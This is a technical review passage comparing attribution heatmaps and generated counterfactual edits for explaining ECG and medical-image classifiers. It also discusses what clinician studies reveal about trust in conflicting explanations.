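Geiger and colleagues generated counterfactuals with two kinds of model. A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses the image into a short code, and a search changes the code until the classifier is 99% confident that the decoded image is normal. A diffusion model adds noise to the image and then removes it step by step, guided towards a healthy result without using the classifier. The team evaluated the maps on 80 manometry recordings, 263 chest X-rays and 277 brain MRI scans with marked regions. The table gives the share of each map's total score inside those regions, calculated from the reported shares outside them.

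| Map | Manometry | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG from zeros | 15% | 8% | 35% |
| IG from a blurred copy | 11% | 13% | 19% |
| IG from a random healthy image | 17% | 6% | 25% |
| IG from the VAE counterfactual | 28% | 12% | 39% |
| IG from the diffusion counterfactual | 25% | 15% | 40% |
| Raw difference from the VAE counterfactual | 13% | 3% | 11% |
| Raw difference from the diffusion counterfactual | 9% | 3% | 10% |

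The counterfactual baselines did better than an all-zero baseline on all three data sets, but most of the score still fell outside the marked regions. On chest X-rays, a blurred copy did slightly better than the VAE counterfactual and slightly worse than the diffusion one. The generated X-rays were only a little more like healthy ones than the originals were. The low scores for a random healthy image suggest that the baseline should resemble the patient's own image, since another person's anatomy adds differences unrelated to the disease.

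Geiger and colleagues prefer IG to the raw difference $x - x^*$ because the raw difference includes everything the generator changed, even small artefacts that don't affect the classifier. IG multiplies each change by the classifier's average gradient, so changes like these score near zero. IG also has completeness, which the raw difference lacks. The raw difference did about as well as IG on only one measure, ranking pixels inside the marked regions, and only for the VAE on manometry.

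These results concern plausibility, although the paper also describes the maps as more faithful. The researchers removed the highest-ranked pixels, but the outcome depended on what replaced them. They also made a map that kept only the scores inside the marked regions. Removing its top pixels did not consistently lower the classifier's confidence faster than removing those of other maps. Either the classifier used information outside the marked regions, or the alterations themselves disrupted its predictions. The researchers couldn't tell which, so they did not use these tests to judge the maps.

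### A resting ECG as the baseline

Getnet and colleagues' classifier uses a three-lead wireless ECG to identify which of seven activities, from sitting to running, a person is doing. It was 98.5% accurate on data from 54 people. Their baseline is an ECG recorded during sitting instead of one from a generator, so the scores explain why the classifier chose walking, for example, over sitting.

Two ECGs rarely start at the same point in a heartbeat. If an R peak in one lines up with a flat stretch in the other, IG sees a large difference that has nothing to do with the activity. The researchers therefore slide the baseline $b$ along the target $t$ by up to one heartbeat and choose the shift $p$ that gives the largest value of

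$$\Big| \sum_k t_k\, b_{k+p} \Big|$$

With the resting ECG as the baseline, the regions around the P and T waves scored highest and the QRS complex scored low. Getnet and colleagues attribute this to exercise having little effect on the QRS complex. The low QRS score also follows from the IG formula, which multiplies the gradient by the difference between the input and the baseline. That difference is small when two similar QRS complexes line up. The evaluation has no matching maps with a flat-line baseline, so it doesn't show how much using the resting ECG changed the result.

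A single time shift can't align recordings with different heart rates. At 60 beats a minute the R peaks are 1,000 milliseconds apart, and at 100 beats a minute they are 600 milliseconds apart, so lining up one pair leaves the next pair 400 milliseconds apart. The problem is worse in AF because the intervals keep changing. A patient who is always in AF also has no normal resting ECG to use, unless the hospital kept one from before the disease began.

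### What a shared reference costs

Using a counterfactual as the baseline for integrated gradients (IG) removes one source of disagreement between IG and edits, but the two can still disagree when findings are redundant. The toy classifier's baseline has neither finding and is already a valid counterfactual, yet IG and the single edits differ.

The IG map can also depend on which counterfactual is used as the baseline. If a classifier requires both a missing P wave and an irregular rhythm, correcting either one reverses the diagnosis. When the baseline is the signal with the P wave restored, IG assigns all the attribution to the P wave and none to the rhythm, because the rhythm is the same in both signals. Using the signal with a regular rhythm as the baseline reverses the scores. Geiger and colleagues also averaged IG over 50 counterfactuals, which would help here only if they included both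 kinds of edit.

When integrated gradients (IG) uses a counterfactual as its baseline, it can give nonzero scores only to features that the counterfactual changed. Suppose a classifier recognises collapsed lungs partly from a label that one hospital prints on its X-rays. If the counterfactual repaired the lung but kept the label, the IG map would highlight the lung and give the label a score of zero. The map would overlap well with the region experts marked, but it would not show that the classifier relies on the label. The classifier's output for the counterfactual could reveal the problem, because it would stay high if the label mattered much.

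A generator guided by the classifier is more likely to change the label because it keeps searching until the classifier labels the image normal. But the edit then depends partly on the classifier, and IG multiplies that edit by the same classifier's gradients. Geiger and colleagues included the diffusion model partly to avoid this circularity. In *GradCFA*, Sanderson, Mao and Woo (2025) link the two explanations even more closely by averaging the gradients from the counterfactual search to produce attribution scores.

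When integrated gradients and a counterfactual edit share a generated ECG as their reference, an error in that ECG can appear in both. If both highlight the P wave, their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two separate methods. Using a recorded ECG as the reference avoids generator errors. Edits that weren't used to create the baseline, such as changing only the P wave by a set amount, can also provide a separate check on the integrated gradients map.

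## Edited ECGs compared with heatmaps

Jang and Jo explained their AF classifier with six attribution methods, a generated edit and a test based on medical concepts. Four of the six heatmaps highlighted the P-wave region. The edit weakened the P waves and also made the rhythm irregular, which a heatmap cannot directly show. The two kinds of explanation agree on the P wave but do not show whether the classifier also uses the rhythm.

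### Eight explanations of one classifier

Jang and Jo built ExECG, an open-source Python library that lets researchers run different explanation methods on the same ECG model. Every method gets the same signal and explains the same output, which meets one of Sarpong and Commey's conditions for a fair comparison. Jang and Jo also explained a second network, which estimates blood potassium. High potassium makes the T wave taller and more pointed, widens the QRS complex and lengthens the PR interval.

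The concept test, TCAV, starts from groups of example ECGs, such as recordings with a slow heart rate. It finds the direction inside a network layer that separates these examples from others, then measures how often a small step in that direction raises the output. A score of 0.5 means the concept has no consistent effect.

| Method | AF classifier | Potassium network |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency | P wave | T wave |
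| SmoothGrad | P wave | T wave |
| IG | Other regions | T wave |
| Grad-CAM | P wave | QRS complex and T wave |
| Grad-CAM++ | Other regions | QRS complex and T wave |
| Guided Grad-CAM | P wave | Many regions |
| Generated edit | Weaker P waves, irregular RR intervals, more variation between peaks | More pointed T waves, wider QRS complex, longer PR interval |
| Concept test | AF | Abnormal T wave |

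Each heatmap comparison uses a single ECG, and Jang and Jo give no agreement score, so the table can't show how often these methods agree. The groupings already change between the two networks, as IG differed from saliency on AF but matched it on potassium. This may be because IG's scores tend to follow signal height when the baseline is zero, and the T wave is usually taller than the P wave.

Jang and Jo take the match between four heatmaps as a sign that the classifier relies on the P wave, but the match is closer to two pieces of evidence than four because the methods are not independent. SmoothGrad averages saliency maps, and guided Grad-CAM can't highlight a place where Grad-CAM is zero. Grad-CAM++ is also closely related to Grad-CAM, differing in how it weights the layer's channels, yet it highlighted a different place.

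The concept test adds little evidence about which sign of AF the model uses. The AF concept scored well above 0.5 in every layer, but any accurate AF classifier should respond to examples of AF, whether it relies on missing P waves or irregular beats. Junctional rhythm and sinus arrhythmia would be better concepts because they separate the two signs. In junctional rhythm the P waves are often missing but the beats are regular, while in sinus arrhythmia the P waves are normal and the beats are irregular.

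### Why heatmaps struggle with timing

A heatmap scores each sample on the height of the signal at that moment. An interval is the time between two moments, so no single sample contains it. *Signal or noise* made this point about the T wave and the QT interval, and the gradient shows why the problem arises.

Let $p(t)$ be the shape of a P wave, $p'(t)$ its slope and $g_t$ the classifier's gradient at time $t$. Making the wave taller by a small fraction $\varepsilon$, or delaying it by a short time $\delta$, changes the output by about

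$$\text{taller: } \varepsilon \sum_t g_t\, p(t) \qquad \text{later: } -\delta \sum_t g_t\, p'(t)$$

A classifier that responds to the height of the P wave can have a gradient with the same sign across the whole wave. For one that responds to timing, the gradient must have opposite signs on the two sides, because delaying the wave lowers its rising side and raises its falling side. Saliency maps omit the signs, so they highlight the P wave in both cases.

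A signed map could keep the difference, but only at fine resolution. Jang and Jo's example settings pool 25 samples at a time to reduce noise. At 250 samples a second, that is 100 milliseconds, about as long as a P wave. If the program averages signed scores, positive and negative scores can cancel, and the plot then won't show the effect of timing.

Irregularity is even harder to show on a heatmap, because it involves at least three beats. R peaks at 0, 800 and 1,600 milliseconds are regular. Moving the middle one to 700 makes the intervals 700 and 900 milliseconds without changing any peak's height. A heatmap might highlight all three R peaks whether the classifier detects the uneven intervals or measures how tall the peaks are.

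The potassium example shows how this complicates comparing heatmaps with an edit. The edit moved the P wave away from the QRS complex, which lengthened the PR interval, and none of the heatmaps showed this change. Jang and Jo conclude that the edit revealed something attribution missed. They may be right, but the network might ignore the PR interval, and the generator might have lengthened it only because long PR intervals accompany high potassium in real patients. The size of the effect is also unclear, because Jang and Jo report that the output rose from 0.005 to 0.5395 in the text but from 0.33 to 0.60 in the caption.

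### How a generator edits an ECG

Jang, Song and Jo (2025) describe ExECG's editing method in more detail in *CoFE*. They trained StyleGAN2, a generative network first developed for images, on 300,000 ECGs from MIMIC-IV. Its generator $G$ turns a list of numbers $w$, called a latent code, into a 12-lead ECG. During training, a second network learns to distinguish generated ECGs from real ones, and the generator learns to produce ECGs that the second network classifies as real.

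To edit a patient's ECG $x$, an encoder $E$ first finds a code that approximately reproduces it:

$$w_0 = E(x), \qquad x_0 = G(w_0) \approx x$$

The program then changes the code in small steps that bring the classifier $F$ closer to a target diagnosis $y^*$:

$$w_{k+1} = w_k - \eta\, \nabla_w\, \mathrm{CE}\big(F(G(w_k)),\, y^*\big)$$

CE is the cross-entropy, which is small when the classifier gives the target a high probability, and $\eta$ is the step size. After a set number of steps, the generator turns the final code into the edited ECG.

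Unlike the 2017 search for counterfactuals, this formula has no term that keeps the edit small. The edited ECG stays near the original only because the search starts there and stops after a limited number of steps. It may therefore contain more changes than were needed to alter the classifier's output. *CoFE* also compares the edited ECG with the recorded one, $x$, although the search started from the reconstruction, $x_0$. If the encoder had already flattened a P wave, the comparison would count that as part of the edit. Measuring the waves in $x_0$ and running the classifier on it would show whether this had happened.

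The generator can also add changes that have no effect on the classifier. In a simple example, a generator has one control $w$ that sets both the loss of the P wave, $a = w$, and the irregularity of the rhythm, $b = w$, because the two usually occur together in its training data. The classifier $F = a$ ignores rhythm, but when the search raises $w$ to raise $F$, the edited ECG also becomes irregular. StyleGAN2 has many more controls, but it also learned from patients in whom these signs occur together.

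An edit made this way is not fully independent of a saliency map either. By the chain rule, each step multiplies the classifier's gradient with respect to the signal by a matrix that describes how the generator's output changes with its code. At the start of the search, the signal gradient is almost the same as the one a saliency map shows, so some agreement between the two methods on the P wave is expected.

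Jang and colleagues applied the method to 1,000 ECGs and measured how the average recording changed.

| Network and target | Feature | Original | Edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| AF classifier, towards AF | P-wave height | 0.09 mV | 0.04 mV |
| AF classifier, towards AF | RR variability | 46 ms | 85 ms |
| Potassium network, higher level | T-wave height | 0.18 mV | 0.58 mV |
| Potassium network, higher level | QRS duration | 96 ms | 122 ms |

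These four changes are statistically significant and match what cardiologists know about both conditions. They show that the pattern in the single AF example is typical of the method, but not which change affected the model's output. The paper also doesn't report how often the search reached its target. In the AF example, the saliency map highlighted the P wave, so it supports only half of the edit.

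*Generative counterfactual framework for explainable artificial intelligence-ECG predictions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a larger study from the same group, includes a partial test with known answers. The researchers edited ECGs for eight networks, generating one edit that raised each network's output and another that lowered it. Six of the networks measure one feature each: the height of the P wave, R wave or T wave, the PR interval, the RR interval, or RR variability. Of the other two, one detects AF and the other estimates potassium.

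Edits that raised the output of the measuring networks produced taller waves, longer RR intervals and more variable rhythms, and edits that lowered it had the opposite effects. The method can therefore change a feature that the network is known to measure, including a timing feature. A stricter test would check that the other features stay the same. An edit for the P-wave network might also make the rhythm irregular, for instance, and that kind of added change could mislead a reader of the AF example.

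Lee and colleagues edited ECGs towards both high and low potassium levels. Edits towards a high level made the T waves taller, lengthened the PR intervals and widened the QRS complexes. Edits towards a low level lowered the T waves and ST segments, made the P waves taller and produced prominent U waves (small waves that can follow the T wave). In the AF edits, the P waves gradually disappeared as the rhythm became less regular, so both signs again changed together.

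### Segments borrowed from other patients

*UniCoMTE* avoids the need for a generator by copying parts of real ECGs. It builds on CoMTE, a method from *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning on Multivariate Time Series Data* (2020). CoMTE takes a recording from the target class, called a distractor, and looks for the smallest set of channels to copy from it into the original. It minimises

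$$\big(\max(0,\ \tau - F_c(x^*))\big)^2 + \lambda \max(0,\ \lVert A \rVert_1 - \delta)$$

Here $F_c(x^*)$ is the probability of the target class after the edit, and $A$ marks the channels to replace, so $\lVert A \rVert_1$ is the number of channels replaced. The first term is zero once the probability reaches $\tau = 0.95$. The second penalises edits that replace more than $\delta$ channels, and the generator's search has no such penalty on size.

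UniCoMTE searches over combinations of lead and time segment. It first finds similar ECGs from the target class that the classifier labelled correctly. A random hill-climbing search then tries different sets of segments and keeps the changes that help. If this search fails, UniCoMTE tests segments one at a time and adds to the set until the prediction changes. It needs only the classifier's outputs, so it works with existing models. The researchers tested it on a published network that detects six abnormalities.

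For the 149 ECGs that this network had classified as abnormal, UniCoMTE replaced an average of 2.93 segments, and most often two, to change the prediction to normal. The researchers contrast this with the thousands of scores in a SHAP map, but the units differ because one segment can contain many samples. They also did not check whether SHAP's highest scores fell in the segments that UniCoMTE replaced, which would have measured agreement between the two methods.

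They did test whether an edit carries over to other patients. They took a normal ECG that the network had wrongly called abnormal, found an edit that corrected the error, and made the same replacements in other ECGs with the same error. This worked in 43% to 58% of cases, depending on the diagnosis. The lowest figure, for AF, is based on only eight ECGs and probably means that the edit found in one worked in three of the other seven. The test also needs a control, because a false alarm may be so close to the network's threshold that pasting in almost any piece of a normal ECG could correct it.

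Copying from real recordings doesn't guarantee a small edit. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) compares several methods on FreqShapes, an artificial data set in which the researchers know which parts of the signal matter. In the published examples, CoMTE changed a large part of the input and IG highlighted larger areas than necessary. The paper presents a competing method, so its choice of examples may favour that method.

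### Edits that depend on attribution

Some methods use attribution to build the edit, which makes a later comparison between the two less informative. *M-CELS* (2024), for example, learns a saliency map and uses it to decide where to change the signal, so the map and the edit have to match even if both are wrong. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* reports that M-CELS mostly failed to change the prediction to the target on FreqShapes.

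The link is looser in *From Prototypes to Sparse ECG Explanations*, which calls its counterfactuals "SHAP-driven" in its subtitle. The program computes SHAP scores for a set of ECGs and keeps the highest 10%. It turns these into rules about the range of the signal at particular moments, groups ECGs with similar rules, and stores the most central ECG in each group as a prototype. This gives 27 prototypes for five diagnostic classes.

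For a new patient, the program retrieves the most similar prototype of the target class and stretches it so that the R peaks line up. It then ranks samples by the difference in height between the two signals, with double weight near the R peaks. It replaces the top 10% first, then more until the prediction changes. SHAP influences which prototypes are available and supplies the highlights on the final plot, but the program uses the weighted height difference to choose which samples to change. An edit around the R peak may reflect the double weight more than the classifier's behavior.

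| Version | Edits that reach the target | Share of the signal changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole prototype | 100% | 98% |
| Selected samples, without alignment | 100% | 80% |
| Selected samples, with alignment | 81% | 78% |

Even the most selective version changes 78% of the signal. A heatmap that highlighted samples at random would then have 78% of its highlights inside the edit, so that much overlap between SHAP and the edit would be no better than chance. Alignment also lowered the success rate, especially for edits towards hypertrophy (thickened heart muscle), which succeeded in 13% of cases, compared with 99% for edits towards a heart attack. The researchers had only 23 clear examples of hypertrophy to choose prototypes from.

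This method could not reproduce the AF edit in ExECG. It keeps the patient's R peaks in place, so it can remove a P wave but can't make a regular rhythm irregular. The researchers acknowledge that AF would need a different kind of alignment.

### How an edit can mislead

An edited ECG may look unlike anything a heart could produce. Some UniCoMTE edits contained flat stretches because the donor recordings came from faulty or detached electrodes. The researchers removed 821 recordings with almost no variation, but some poor signals remained. Borrowing a segment for one lead can also put that lead out of sync with the others, although all 12 leads record the same beats. In the limb leads, a simple check for this is whether lead II equals the sum of leads I and III at every moment.

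Alignment can itself distort the ECG. If a prototype has one second between beats and a PR interval of 160 milliseconds, squeezing it to fit beats 600 milliseconds apart shortens the PR interval to about 96 milliseconds, below the normal range. The method discards changes shorter than 10 samples, which removes isolated spikes but not errors like this one. When the researchers added noise to the finished aligned edits, the new prediction stayed the same 99.5% of the time. This makes it less likely that the edits rely on a fragile, adversarial pattern, but it doesn't show that the waveforms are realistic.

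An edit that looks wrong to a doctor can still reveal something about the classifier. Two UniCoMTE edits for a slow heart rate left the rate at about 50 beats a minute, and the reviewing clinicians found them misleading. But if the network did switch to "normal" at the same slow rate, something other than the rate must have changed the prediction. The researchers suspect inconsistent labels in the training data. Another edit, meant to correct left bundle branch block, disturbed the PR intervals and introduced signs of AV block, so the classifier classified as normal an ECG that a cardiologist would consider abnormal.

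Changes that accompany the decisive one are harder to detect, because the edited ECG can look entirely realistic. Jang and Jo warn that the extra variation between peaks in their AF example can complicate interpretation. Average measurements, like those in *CoFE*, can't separate the changes. Searching for the fewest segments, as UniCoMTE does, helps, but a single segment can still differ in height, shape and timing at once. *What-If Explanations Over Time* (2026), a survey of counterfactual methods for signals, reports that searches without strong constraints on timing often produce diffuse changes that are hard to interpret.

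Two more edits would help show which feature the AF classifier relies on. One would weaken the P waves without changing the timing of the beats, and the other would change the timing but leave the P waves intact. If the first raised the probability from 0.0005 to about 0.77 and the second had no effect, the four heatmaps would have highlighted the decisive feature, and the irregular rhythm would be a by-product of the generator. If only the second raised the probability, the heatmaps would have highlighted the wrong feature. If neither did so alone, the classifier would need both signs, which a ranking of separate regions could not show.

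Several edits can also be valid for the same patient. The three versions of the prototype method change one ECG in three ways, and a different donor or starting point can make UniCoMTE select other segments. CoMTE tries several distractors, and the prototype method can overlay more than one counterfactual on the plot, but neither step shows which changes the classifier depends on most. Researchers could repeat the search with many donors and count how often each segment appears. If the P wave changed in nearly every successful edit, that would support the four heatmaps better than a single edit can. If half the edits left it unchanged, a doctor who saw only one of them could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

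## What clinicians need when explanations differ

Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, showed intensive-care staff two conflicting explanations of the same alert. The staff mostly did not mind the conflict as long as the alert was right. But every alert in the study was right, and clinicians at the bedside don't know in advance whether an alert is right. The studies of ECG explanations also record what clinicians like, but little about what they decide when the model is wrong.

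### Two explanations of one alert

The participants were seven doctors and seven nurses in Australian intensive care, half of them with more than 20 years of experience. The tool uses hospital records to predict, up to eight hours ahead, whether a patient's condition will trigger the hospital's early-warning system. For each patient, the screen listed the three factors that contributed most to the prediction according to each of two explanation methods.

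For one patient, Method 1 put the vital sign that triggered the alarm at the top of its list, while Method 2 left it out. For the other patient, both lists included the triggering sign but ranked it differently.

Rank agreement, one of Krishna and colleagues' agreement measures, could be higher when Method 2 omits the triggering sign than when both methods include it at different ranks. In the first case, the other two factors can still match in name and rank, so rank agreement can be as high as 2/3. In the second, at most one of the three positions can match, so it is 1/3 or lower. A clinician would probably consider the missing sign the more serious difference.

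Rahman and colleagues describe the explanations as varying in correctness and note whether each list includes the vital sign that triggers the alarm. This tests plausibility more than faithfulness. A model that predicts an alarm hours ahead may rely on a slow change in another vital sign, so the list without the trigger could be more faithful.

The researchers conclude that the discrepancies were not a major concern as long as the alerts were accurate. Twelve of the 14 participants said that an alert should prompt them to review the patient and weigh the alert with everything else they know. A clinician who will examine the patient anyway has less need for a correct explanation. Six trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations, and a senior nurse would take an alert seriously "even if the explanation's not that great". Three said that different explanations can lead to the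 same decision, as different pieces of medical evidence often do.

This tolerance had limits. Twelve participants linked trust to agreement with their own reasoning, and three warned that ambiguous factors could cause confusion. The senior doctor who saw no problem in the disagreement also said that information out of context could "make me less certain". A junior doctor worried that these tools would become "bargaining chips" between clinical teams, because people trust data more than a colleague's intuition. When two explanations conflict, each team could cite the one that supports its position.

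Participants also wanted explanations more for a difficult diagnosis than for a decision about beds, and some expected junior staff to benefit most from them. Rahman and colleagues infer that explanations matter most while a tool is new and less once its users have seen how often it is right.

### When every alert is correct

The researchers chose correct predictions partly to find out whether staff would dismiss a good alert because of a poor explanation. The scenarios therefore can't show whether a convincing explanation would lead staff to accept a false alert, or whether conflicting explanations would help them catch one.

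Testing explanations only on cases the model gets right can make them look helpful even when they lower doctors' overall accuracy. Suppose a classifier is right about 90 of 100 ECGs. Without explanations, doctors accept 85 of the 90 correct results and reject 6 of the 10 wrong ones, so they are right 91 times. With persuasive heatmaps, they accept all 100 results and are right 90 times. In a study that used only the 90 correct results, the doctors' accuracy would rise from 94% to 100% with heatmaps.

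A conflict between explanations could itself be a useful warning, but only if it happens more often when the prediction is wrong. Suppose that 70% of alerts are correct and that two methods disagree on 30% of the correct alerts and 60% of the false ones. When they disagree, the chance that the alert is correct is

$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{0.7 \times 0.3 + 0.3 \times 0.6} \approx 54\%$$

If the methods disagreed equally often on correct and false alerts, the chance would stay at 70%, and a doctor would learn nothing about the alert from the disagreement. Many disagreements between attribution methods arise because the methods are defined differently, so they may well be as common when the model is right as when it is wrong. Researchers could check this for any model by running both methods on records with known outcomes.

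### How clinicians rated ECG explanations

Few researchers ask clinicians about the explanations they produce. *From Prototypes to Sparse ECG Explanations* cites a review of 213 cardiology studies, of which 43% did not validate their explanations and only 11% involved clinical experts.

*Clinical usability of deep learning-based saliency maps for occlusion myocardial infarction identification* (Riek, Gokhale and colleagues, 2024) reports how three clinicians rated saliency maps from a network that detects heart attacks caused by a blocked coronary artery. They read 100 ECGs from patients with chest pain, judging each one without help before seeing its saliency map and answering questions on a scale from −3 to +3. On average, they rated the maps 0.96 for clinical relevance and 0.66 for helpfulness, lower than their confidence in the network's predictions (1.71).

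The maps often highlighted leads I and aVL even when other leads had obvious ST changes. Riek and colleagues think this was partly because some layers combined all 12 leads. If so, a clinician who took the highlighted leads as the site of the damage could be misled. The clinicians were about as accurate as the network, with an AUC of 0.855 compared with 0.872. They gave their own judgement before seeing each map, so the ratings don't show whether a map would have changed their minds.

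Heatmaps did worse in Storås, Andersen and colleagues (2023), *Usefulness of Heat Map Explanations for Deep-Learning-Based Electrocardiogram Analysis*. Two physicians, neither of them a cardiologist, examined Grad-CAM maps from a network that predicts a patient's sex from an ECG. They expected the maps to highlight the same part of every QRS complex, but most didn't. Neither physician could connect the highlighted areas to a consistent feature. Their confidence in the network fell. But doctors can't tell a patient's sex from an ECG, so the physicians had no expected answer to compare the maps with, and a faithful map might have looked just as strange to them.

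Edited ECGs have had somewhat better ratings. *UniCoMTE* edits an ECG by borrowing segments from other patients' recordings. Seven clinicians specialising in cardiology rated how much more apparent each edit made the diagnostic criteria, from 1 (misleading) to 5 (very helpful), and the average was 3.69. Right bundle branch block had the highest average (4.04) and a slow heart rate the lowest (3.11), with opinions on the latter divided between clear and misleading. Some details of the survey are inconsistent. The researchers describe choosing 47 ECGs but report 60 questionnaire items, and they thank nine clinicians for taking part rather than seven, including a co-author.

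On a scale where neutral is 0 and the best possible rating is 1, the edits score about 0.35 and the maps in Riek and colleagues score 0.22. The raters, diagnoses and questions all differed, so this gap is not good evidence that edits help more. The *UniCoMTE* question is also about the ECG criteria, so an edit could earn a 5 for illustrating a diagnosis well and still give the clinician little information about the classifier.

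### Why their preferences differ

Clinicians who were asked to choose between formats usually preferred a display of which inputs mattered, such as a heatmap, to a counterfactual. *Explainable AI (XAI) for Arrhythmia detection from electrocardiograms* (Beck and John, 2025) surveyed five clinical professionals, all of whom preferred a saliency map to a counterfactual. *Clinicians' Voice* (Röber, Goedhart and Birbil, 2024) interviewed 11 Dutch clinicians about a simple example with tabular data. Most preferred a bar chart of feature importance to a counterfactual or a set of rules, because they could understand it at a glance. But the three ECG practitioners interviewed for *From Prototypes to Sparse ECG Explanations* strongly favoured a single counterfactual with the important regions highlighted.

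The quality of the drawings explains part of this. Beck and John's survey showed the counterfactual as three traces: the patient's ECG, an edited normal version and an average example of the arrhythmia. Several respondents found it unclear because the arrhythmia did not look realistic, and one expected a version with many leads to be chaotic. A clearer drawing of the same edit might have had more support. *UniCoMTE* draws the edited trace in red beneath the original on a normal 12-lead plot.

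The options offered also mattered. The practitioners who favoured a counterfactual could have highlights included with it, so they did not have to give up the heatmap. The clinicians who rated *UniCoMTE* judged the edits without comparing them with a heatmap.

Familiarity may also favour importance scores. Two of the people Röber and colleagues interviewed already knew this format and said this might bias them. Others distrusted its simplicity, and one asked, "is it really then that simple?" One clinician objected that a counterfactual describes a different patient, and wondered why anyone should look at that patient when there are endless others. The question is fair because several edits can reverse the same prediction.

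The right amount of detail depends on where the clinician works. One practitioner in *From Prototypes to Sparse ECG Explanations* suggested a single highlighted heartbeat for non-urgent cases on a general ward and a short reason for the abnormal result in an emergency department. The same expert suggested that specialist clinics could use several counterfactuals to distinguish subtypes of a disease, and wanted detailed scores for each lead for research. A survey that doesn't specify the setting may therefore get different answers from people with similar views.

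None of these preferences is evidence of faithfulness. Beck and John's own network processed one heartbeat at a time, in 0.6-second segments. An atrial premature beat comes too early, which a single segment does not properly show. The saliency maps for these beats did not consistently match how people recognise them. A doctor could like the format and still not learn from it that the network lacked the timing information it needed.

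### From highlighted regions to named findings

*An Explainable AI Application (AF'fective) to Support Monitoring of Patients* (Wan Jou She and colleagues, 2025) reports a study that let physicians change the explanation instead of only rating it. Over three stages, 23 Japanese physicians, most of them cardiologists, helped design a system that estimates the risk of atrial fibrillation returning after ablation. An early version used a convolutional network and drew Grad-CAM highlights on the ECG. The physicians said the highlights might explain the prediction but did not help them interpret the trace.

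The team replaced the highlights with seven findings that cardiologists already use, such as a P wave longer than 125 milliseconds or a long PR interval. They then used SHAP to score how much each finding raised or lowered the risk. This also required a new model, a Cox regression, which is a statistical model of the time until an event. Its inputs are the named findings, so the explanation refers to exactly what the model used. If the team had kept the convolutional network and labeled a highlighted region "long P wave", the label would have been a guess about what the network detected there.

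In the last stage, seven cardiologists tried the system with data from 11 real patients. They rated its usefulness at 4.22 out of 7, where 4 is neutral, and the reliability of its information at 3.38 out of 5. The team takes the reliability rating as a sign that explanations help doctors accept a system. The rating is also a reason for concern, because the cardiologists judged the information fairly reliable without being told how accurate the model was.

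The model had a sensitivity of 83% and a specificity of 58%. Of the 502 patients in its development data, 66 developed AF. At those rates, it would correctly flag about 55 of the 66 and wrongly flag about 183 of the other 436, so only 23% of the patients it called high-risk would develop AF. A doctor needs a figure like this more than a chart of seven findings, though it may differ after ablation, when AF often returns.

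Named findings also encouraged some cardiologists to mistakenly treat each one as something to correct, and one cardiologist asked, "so what should I do". She et al. warn that a finding can raise the model's risk score without causing AF, so changing it might not help the patient. The cardiologists also wanted to know why a patient's risk had risen since an earlier visit. For a network that reads the ECG directly, IG could address this with the earlier ECG as the baseline, if the heartbeats could be aligned.

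### Whether validation is enough

Some clinicians think a well-tested model needs little explanation. Allgårdh, Helgesson and Kihlbom (2026), in *Physicians' perspectives on artificial intelligence in electrocardiography in clinical practice*, interviewed 12 Stockholm physicians, four of them in cardiology, and found both this view and its opposite. One physician said that doctors need to know which part of the ECG an algorithm considered, but also accepted that full transparency may be unnecessary, as it is for a troponin test, which measures a protein released by damaged heart muscle. Another would accept an unexplained result for CRP, a blood marker of inflammation, but wanted more solid evidence before believing an AI that suggested atrial fibrillation. None of the 12 had used such a system in practice, so these views were expectations.

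Doctors use laboratory tests safely without knowing how they work, because they know the tests' error rates. When Röber and colleagues asked eight clinicians about trust, three said that trust follows once a device has passed testing and certification. But a troponin test measures one substance, whereas a classifier can use anything that separated the patients in its training data, including noise from one hospital's machines. Allgårdh and colleagues therefore want validation to cover different ECG devices, poor signals, misplaced electrodes and rare conditions. Explanations can help find shortcuts such as reliance on machine noise, but developers who can run several methods on thousands of ECGs are better placed to find them than a doctor looking at a single patient's heatmap.

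Bhardwaj, Vasudev and Jayaraman (2026) are more worried about the harm an explanation can do. Their June letter, *From signal to bedside*, responds to *Signal or noise*, the Utrecht comparison of 12 attribution methods. They accept its results but warn that a heatmap can look convincing without being faithful. They argue that a tool that helps only slightly and might mislead could do harm by fixing a doctor's attention on the wrong diagnosis. They base their view that the help is slight on the rating of 0.66 from three clinicians, and they treat the effect on actual decisions as an open question. *Artificial intelligence in pediatric arrhythmias* (2026), a review, similarly warns that clinicians may accept a wrong classification because an appealing graphic comes with it.

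Röber and colleagues cite experiments by van der Waa and colleagues (2021) and Jabbour and colleagues (2023) in which explanations did not help participants identify incorrect predictions. This supports part of the letter's concern, since a doctor can't rely on an explanation to expose an error. These findings don't settle whether two conflicting explanations would help more.

The ECG studies above do not answer this question. The clinicians who rated *UniCoMTE* and the physicians in Storås and colleagues saw explanations only of correct predictions. Riek and colleagues report average ratings instead of changes in diagnosis.

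Bhardwaj and colleagues call for randomised reader studies, in which some clinicians see only the AI's predictions and others see explanations too. These studies would compare the two groups' diagnostic accuracy, how well their confidence matched it, and how often they overrode the model's errors. To test how disagreement between explanations affects clinicians, such a study would also need one group that sees two matching explanations and another that sees two conflicting ones.

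Another group could see heatmaps from a network with random weights. If these readers changed their diagnoses as often as readers with real heatmaps, the effect would come from seeing any heatmap, whatever it highlighted. The study would also need enough wrong predictions. A classifier that is right 95% of the time makes about five errors in 100 ECGs, too few to measure how often readers catch them.

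### Six requirements for showing explanations

The evidence supports six requirements for a system whose explanations might conflict. Clinicians asked for some of these directly, and support for the others comes mainly from technical work.

| Requirement | Evidence from clinicians | Evidence from technical work |
|---|---|---|
| Known accuracy | Six of 14 participants in Rahman and colleagues trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations, and about half of those in Röber and colleagues asked about the model's data or validation | Han and colleagues' 99.2% accuracy came from only one patient per diagnosis |
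| Familiar ECG display | Respondents in Beck and John found an unrealistic trace confusing | None |
| Named findings | Physicians working with She and colleagues found highlights on the ECG unhelpful for interpreting it | *Signal or noise* points out that a heatmap marks a place but not the feature that mattered there |
| A stated question for each method | No direct request, but the physicians in Storås and colleagues had trouble understanding how the heatmaps came about | Koenen and Wright reversed a ranking by changing only the baseline |
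| Visible disagreement | Mixed: participants in Rahman and colleagues tolerated conflicts, but three warned about confusing factors | *Signal or noise* found low correlations between unrelated methods |
| Brevity | Seven of 14 participants in Rahman and colleagues wanted simple, concise or optional explanations | None |

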